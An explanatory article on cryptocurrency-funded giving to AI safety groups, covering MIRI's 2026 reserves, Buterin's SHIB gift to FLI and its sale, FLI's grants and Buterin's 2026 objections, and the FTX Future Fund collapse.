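In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the shortfall against the $6 million goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI said the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. With the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold, they come to about $26.3 million, or 2.6 times the expected amount. That would fund 3.3 years at the 2026 budget and is not far below the $29.6 million MIRI had at the end of 2021. Almost none of this increase appears in the 2025 accounts, which include neither the two gifts nor, judging by the totals, the matching grant.

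Moskovitz's gift was more than twice as large as Buterin's 2021 gift and had no reported connection to cryptocurrency. The $2.9 million gift probably came from a cryptocurrency investor, because it was the only anonymous gift in the announcement and MIRI lists "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026" among its largest contributors. If so, it was MIRI's largest gift from a crypto investor since 2021, and it came weeks after a fundraiser in which MIRI thought weak cryptocurrency prices had kept such donors away.

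## Other cryptocurrency money in AI safety from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin also made a far larger gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The gift was in Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him half the supply. FLI's tax return for that year, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists $665,882,523 in noncash gifts. That is about 33 times the amount MIRI announced in May and more than 1,000 times the $468,809 FLI spent in 2020.

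### How the SHIB became about half a billion dollars

SHIB's anonymous creator, known as Ryoshi, gave Buterin half the coin's supply in August 2020. Ryoshi wrote that the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin didn't sell, according to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). The coin's makers also wanted to advertise Buterin's holding, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026).

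Buterin was in a hurry to sell, so he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He had to add it to another number that he kept in his backpack. He sold some SHIB for ether, then split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid fund.

CryptoRelief's share was more than 50 trillion SHIB plus some other joke coins, worth an estimated $1.2 billion. SHIB's price then fell 33 percent, although CryptoRelief had not yet sold its coins. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably raise much less than the estimated value, because too few people were trading SHIB to absorb so many tokens.

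The problem is easy to calculate for pools on Uniswap, the exchange where Buterin sold his joke coins. In the simplest kind of pool, ignoring fees, the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of ether (ETH) stays the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and 1,000 ETH, so one token costs 0.001 ETH. A charity with another million tokens would value them at 1,000 ETH. If it sells them all to the pool, the pool ends up with 2 million tokens and 500 ETH. The charity gets 500 ETH, half of what it expected, and the token's price falls by three quarters.

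Selling a larger holding brings in an even smaller share of its value at the starting price. Ten million tokens would be worth 10,000 ETH at that price but would bring in only 909 ETH, because the pool held only 1,000 ETH. The price recovers only if other people buy the tokens with ether. Marszalek therefore advised CryptoRelief to sell slowly.

Buterin had made the main SHIB pool much thinner by withdrawing his share. The ether left in it was worth roughly $3.8 million at the price MIRI used to value his gift. He expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its tokens, a reasonable guess for so thin a market. But by his account FLI raised roughly $500 million, and CryptoRelief raised about as much from its half.

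FLI's tax returns show that its net assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million a year later, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, an article reposted from BitcoinEthereumNews.com, nevertheless denies that FLI raised $500 million. It attributes sales of about $463.9 million to CryptoRelief, working through the trading firm Wintermute. The $500 million and the $463.9 million probably came from separate halves of Buterin's SHIB, which would make the total about $1 billion.

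Most of the gap between $665.9 million and $500 million comes from the same accounting that affected MIRI's MKR, which records any fall in price before the sale as a separate loss. FLI reported a loss of $123,558,439 on asset sales in 2021. If all of that loss came from the donated tokens, the gift was worth about $542 million after the sales, 19 percent less than when FLI received it.

Not all of the $542 million was in dollars. At the end of 2021, FLI held $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in "other securities" and $123.9 million in "other assets". Either of the last two categories could have included unsold cryptocurrency, which may be why Buterin's figure is lower.

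### From FLI to Lightcone and back

The table shows FLI's finances before and after the gift. Contributions, spending and net assets up to 2024 are from ProPublica. Grants are from Intellispect for 2021, FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022, and FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024. All 2025 figures are from FLI's *Financial Statements* for that year.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Grants | Net assets at year-end |
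|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $481,825 | $468,809 | | $2,360,211 |
| 2021 | $670,530,459 | $16,065,773 | $13,521,246 | $537,063,467 |
| 2022 | $21,898 | $379,048,482 | $372,709,520 | $11,577,504 |
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $16,317,712 | $9,199,231 | $1,207,674 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $17,399,051 | $7,262,618 | $5,088,435 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $46,191,762 | $26,723,738 | $4,277,841 |

FLI's net assets fell by $525 million in 2022, partly because its investments lost $150.8 million in that year's slump, or 28 percent of what it had owned at the start of the year. That was more than it had lost in 2021 selling a memecoin in a thin market. MIRI's investment losses in 2022 came to 7 percent of its net assets, partly because it had kept more than half its money in cash, while FLI had kept about 15 percent in cash and savings.

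The other reason was $372.7 million in grants, much of it to organisations that FLI was setting up. FLI gave $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for people seeking grants. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the first must be earlier, because Siviq's summary of Lightcone's 2022 return already shows revenue of $163.3 million. The second probably dates from 2022 too, since FLI's grants in 2023 and 2024 were too small to include it.

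FLI's accounts show $389.2 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, but the grants Kindora lists for what appear to be the same years total $207.1 million. Kindora lists only recipients in the United States, so much of the other $182 million may have gone abroad.

Lightcone now provides nearly all of FLI's funding. Kindora lists a $21,050,000 grant from Lightcone to FLI, exactly the value of the donated investments in FLI's 2024 accounts. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI another $45,197,838, which was 99 percent of FLI's income. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI says in *Finances* that it raised $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment.

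FLI's own balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to how long it can operate. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered less than six weeks of its 2025 spending, but Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022. MIRI, by contrast, kept its windfall in its own accounts.

### What FLI has funded

Only part of the SHIB money has gone to AI safety. The Improve the News Foundation, for example, received $8.3 million in three grants for what FLI described as truth-finding tools and a better "informational ecosystem". It is the largest recipient among the US grants that Kindora lists, excluding FLI's own circle of organisations and a community foundation that passes money on to other projects.

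The FLI grants whose stated purpose is specifically AI total about $3.0 million. They include $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risk, $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and $120,000 for The Future Society's advocacy on the EU's AI Act. Outside AI, FLI funded university research on the consequences of nuclear war and gave $1.1 million to launch a biodiversity conservation platform.

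These sums leave out grants to foreign organisations, the $26.7 million FLI granted in 2025, and FLI's own programmes, which cost more than its grants in 2024. Still, not all of the $665.9 million was funding for AI safety, nor was it all spent in 2021.

### Buterin's objections in 2026

On 13 March 2026 Buterin posted an account of the gift on X and criticised how FLI had changed. FLI had won him over with a roadmap that covered all the major risks to humanity's survival, along with projects to promote peace and better public reasoning. Since then, he wrote, it had made "cultural and political action" its main method. Malwa reported that he had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

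FLI's accounts support part of this. It spent $960,938 on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. But grants to other charities were still 58 percent of its spending in 2025, and the accounts don't show how much of the grant money paid for campaigns.

Buterin mainly objects to how FLI wants to prevent engineered pandemics. By his account, FLI's chief strategy is to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that synthesise biological material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile", because people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or remove them with further training. He argued that anyone who relies on such safeguards will then want to ban open-source AI, since people can modify any model they have downloaded. He thinks this reasoning ends in helping one trusted company dominate the world and stopping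 everyone else from catching up.

The first step of this argument is stronger than the later ones. Even if a model's safeguards fail, safeguards on a synthesis machine can still help, because someone who has tricked the model still needs the machine. A group can also support limits on some open models without wanting a single company to win. Buterin himself noted that FLI has looked for ways to keep AI from concentrating power, and he praised its "pro-human AI declaration" for uniting people across political parties and continents.

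He also warned that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, although those agencies may be a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. This objection applies to regulation in general, whether or not safeguards work.

FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's request for comment. Buterin himself reported FLI's justification, which was that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) is approaching quickly and FLI has to act aggressively to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. On its finances page, FLI calls his gift "large and unconditional" and credits it with helping to guarantee its independence. FLI also says that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

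CoinDesk's article described FLI as deploying hundreds of millions of dollars in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. FLI's accounts suggest the sum so far is smaller. It spent $79.9 million from 2023 to 2025, including its grants for news and biodiversity. Its much larger transfers in 2022 mostly went to other organisations, which may still spend the money on campaigns.

### The FTX Future Fund

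FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who said that effective altruism motivated his giving. In 2022 its charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes. The exchange collapsed that November. The fund's entire leadership resigned, citing "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had financed the fund, according to Fortune (2022). They believed the fund would be unable to honour most of its current grants.

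This risk differed from a fall in the price of donated tokens because grantees were relying on promises from a donor whose wealth depended on the exchange. A charity can't protect itself by selling tokens it has never received. MIRI had faced a small version of this problem with Ben Delo's money.

Some grantees that had already been paid faced claims for repayment. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can try to recover certain payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. A charity may have to return a grant even if it did nothing wrong, and it may already have spent the money on salaries. Fortune also predicted that the scandal would hurt AI safety research by damaging the reputation of effective altruism, which had supporters at several AI laboratories and at MIRI.

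### Donors with mixed fortunes

It isn't always clear which gifts count as cryptocurrency money. Jed McCaleb's gift to MIRI clearly does, because he gave it in XRP. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype years before bitcoin existed, so his gifts count only if he funded them with cryptocurrency. He also has more influence than most donors. He has sat on FLI's board since it was founded, and FLI names him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions.

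### Sales, conditions and repayment

The gifts to MIRI and FLI differ from the Future Fund's grants in who carried the risk after the announcement.

| Money | When the recipient sold | Donor's conditions | Risk of losing it to the donor or creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKR to MIRI | Soon after receipt | Yearly spending limit until 2025 | No known claim |
| Ether to MIRI | By the end of 2021 | None announced | No known claim |
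| SHIB to FLI | Largely in 2021, though some tokens may have remained | None | No known claim |
| FTX Future Fund grants | No tokens to sell | Varied by grant | Unpaid grants lost, and claims for repayment of some paid ones |

MIRI avoided the fall in MKR by selling early, but a charity can also lose money on what it buys with the proceeds. FLI sold a donated memecoin for far more than the donor had thought possible, then lost $150.8 million on its investments the following year.

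The MKR donor's conditions would not have prevented Buterin's dispute with FLI. A yearly limit might have slowed the 2022 transfers, but it would have left FLI free to choose its methods. Buterin would have needed to restrict the purpose of the gift, for example by tying it to the roadmap FLI had shown him. He had little reason to negotiate such terms in 2021 for tokens he expected to bring in at most $25 million.
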